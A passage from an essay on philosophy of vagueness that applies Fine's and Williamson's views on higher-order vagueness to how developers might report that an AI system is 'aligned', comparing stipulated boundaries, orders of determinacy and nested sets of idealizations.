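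Of these responses, the local test requires a judge to give up the least. It keeps ordinary reasoning intact, and a judge can still say explicitly that a claim is super-true. Like the others, it doesn't locate the last admissible step.

### Fine's later view

Higher-order vagueness is one of Fine's reasons for giving up supervaluationism. Supervaluationists say that no step is *determinately* the boundary of the admissible ones. In his 2017 paper, Fine objects that this only moves the sharp line from between "admissible" and "inadmissible" to between "determinately admissible" and "not determinately admissible", or to a higher order still. He also doubts that philosophers can define vagueness by the existence of borderline cases, because a word with no borderline cases would still be vague if it had borderline borderline cases. Adding borderline borderline cases to the definition raises the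 same problem one order up.

So he does not use "determinately". He suggests that a range of cases can be vague, much as a row of stepping-stones can be uneven although no single stone is. The new account is based on *uses*, which are patterns of applying a word that fit its meaning and the facts. "Not A" is true under a use if A is not true under any use compatible with it. Two uses can be compatible even if nobody could adopt both at once.

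This lets Fine separate two principles that people tend to conflate. The first is that it is never the case that a step is admissible and the next one isn't. The second is that if a step is admissible, so is the next. In classical logic they are equivalent, and applying the second repeatedly makes j15 admissible if j0 is. Fine accepts only the first. A judge can then refuse to draw a line between steps 8 and 9 without having to call step 9 admissible because step 8 is.

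Fine thinks people move from the first principle to the second because of an illusion. When they get stuck partway along a series, they imagine they can step outside their ordinary practice and answer that it is neither true that the word applies to the case nor true that it doesn't. According to Fine, there is no such answer. If he is right, an auditor who reports that "Q is aligned" is neither true nor false is under the same illusion.

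Fine gave a fuller account in a 2020 book, but Williamson is not persuaded. He objects that the new logic gives up too much ordinary reasoning, since "not B" no longer follows from "not both A and B" and "A". Ruth might know that Q and R aren't both aligned, learn that Q is, and still be unable to conclude that R isn't. Williamson also points out that a "determinately" operator is easy to define in Fine's own formal framework, where DA is true under a use if A is true under every compatible use. Fine has to say that this clear definition doesn't give the operator a meaning. The vagueness needn't be very global, since the logic allows a single patch of color to be indeterminate with respect to "red" and "orange" together. By the same reasoning, "Q is aligned" and "R is aligned" could be indeterminate as a pair, though neither could be indeterminate alone.

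Losing that inference seems a serious drawback for anyone who has to draw conclusions from a safety report. But Fine's view would change surprisingly little in a careful report. The developer could no longer write "determinately aligned" or say that the claim about P is indeterminate, but it could still publish P's shortfall at each step, decline to say where the admissible steps end, and deny that they end at any particular one.

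### Reporting a claim when the boundary is unclear

The simplest practice is to stipulate a boundary. If a developer announces that steps 0 to 8 are admissible, then P is aligned. Hao-Cheng Fu, whose work the essay on Keefe builds on, thinks people do something similar whenever they use a vague word, by relying on some well-defined set of precisifications at the time. A stipulated boundary gives a clear answer that others can check, but it is arbitrary, and developers who stipulate different boundaries can't compare their results. A developer that picks the boundary after seeing the scores can also choose one that gives the result it wants, such as 10.

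A developer could instead require determinacy to a stated order, starting from an idealization that nobody disputes, such as j0. First-order determinacy then requires a pass at steps 0 to 6, second-order at steps 0 to 12, and third-order at all sixteen steps. P meets only the first requirement. This leaves a margin for disagreement about what counts as "admissible", so most such disputes don't affect the verdict on a system that passes at a high order.

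The margin depends on how far each idealized Ruth would stretch the word. The six-step margin is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. If the margin were four steps, second-order determinacy would require a pass only at steps 0 to 8, and P would meet it. Readers would also struggle with the result, because "determinately determinately aligned" sounds like mere emphasis. Fine remarked in 1975 that intuitions seem to run out after the second or third order.

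The third practice is to publish verdicts for a series of sets, each containing the one before, and to name the largest set on which the claim holds.

| Idealizations included | P's largest shortfall | "P is aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| i1, i2 and steps 0 to 6 | 8 | true |
| i1, i2 and steps 0 to 10 | 10 | true |
| i1, i2 and steps 0 to 11 | 11 | neither |
| i1, i2 and steps 0 to 15 | 15 | neither |

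The developer can then write that P is aligned on i1, i2 and every step up to 10, and fails from step 11 on. Readers don't have to settle what is admissible first, and those with different views of the machine can each find their own answer. No row after the first failure can be "true", because enlarging a set never makes an untrue claim true. The report also avoids the word "determinately", so Fine could accept the claims about individual steps, and an epistemicist could accept the whole sentence.

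Nested sets need an order, though, and the developer could make its system look better by leaving until last the idealizations on which the system fails. It should therefore fix the order before anyone computes the scores, and add the least disputed idealizations first. A single cut-off can also leave out useful information. Suppose people also dispute how long Ruth may stay on the sheep farm, and P passes up to step 10 after a short stay but only up to step 7 after a long one. If every set includes both kinds of stay, the largest set on which the claim holds stops at step 7, and readers who would admit only short stays won't learn that P passes up to step 10 on those. The developer should report both limits.

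The table also doesn't give the single yes-or-no answer that some readers need. A regulator deciding whether to license P still has to choose a row. The regulator can say which row it chose and why, and a critic who prefers another row can check whether it gives a different answer.
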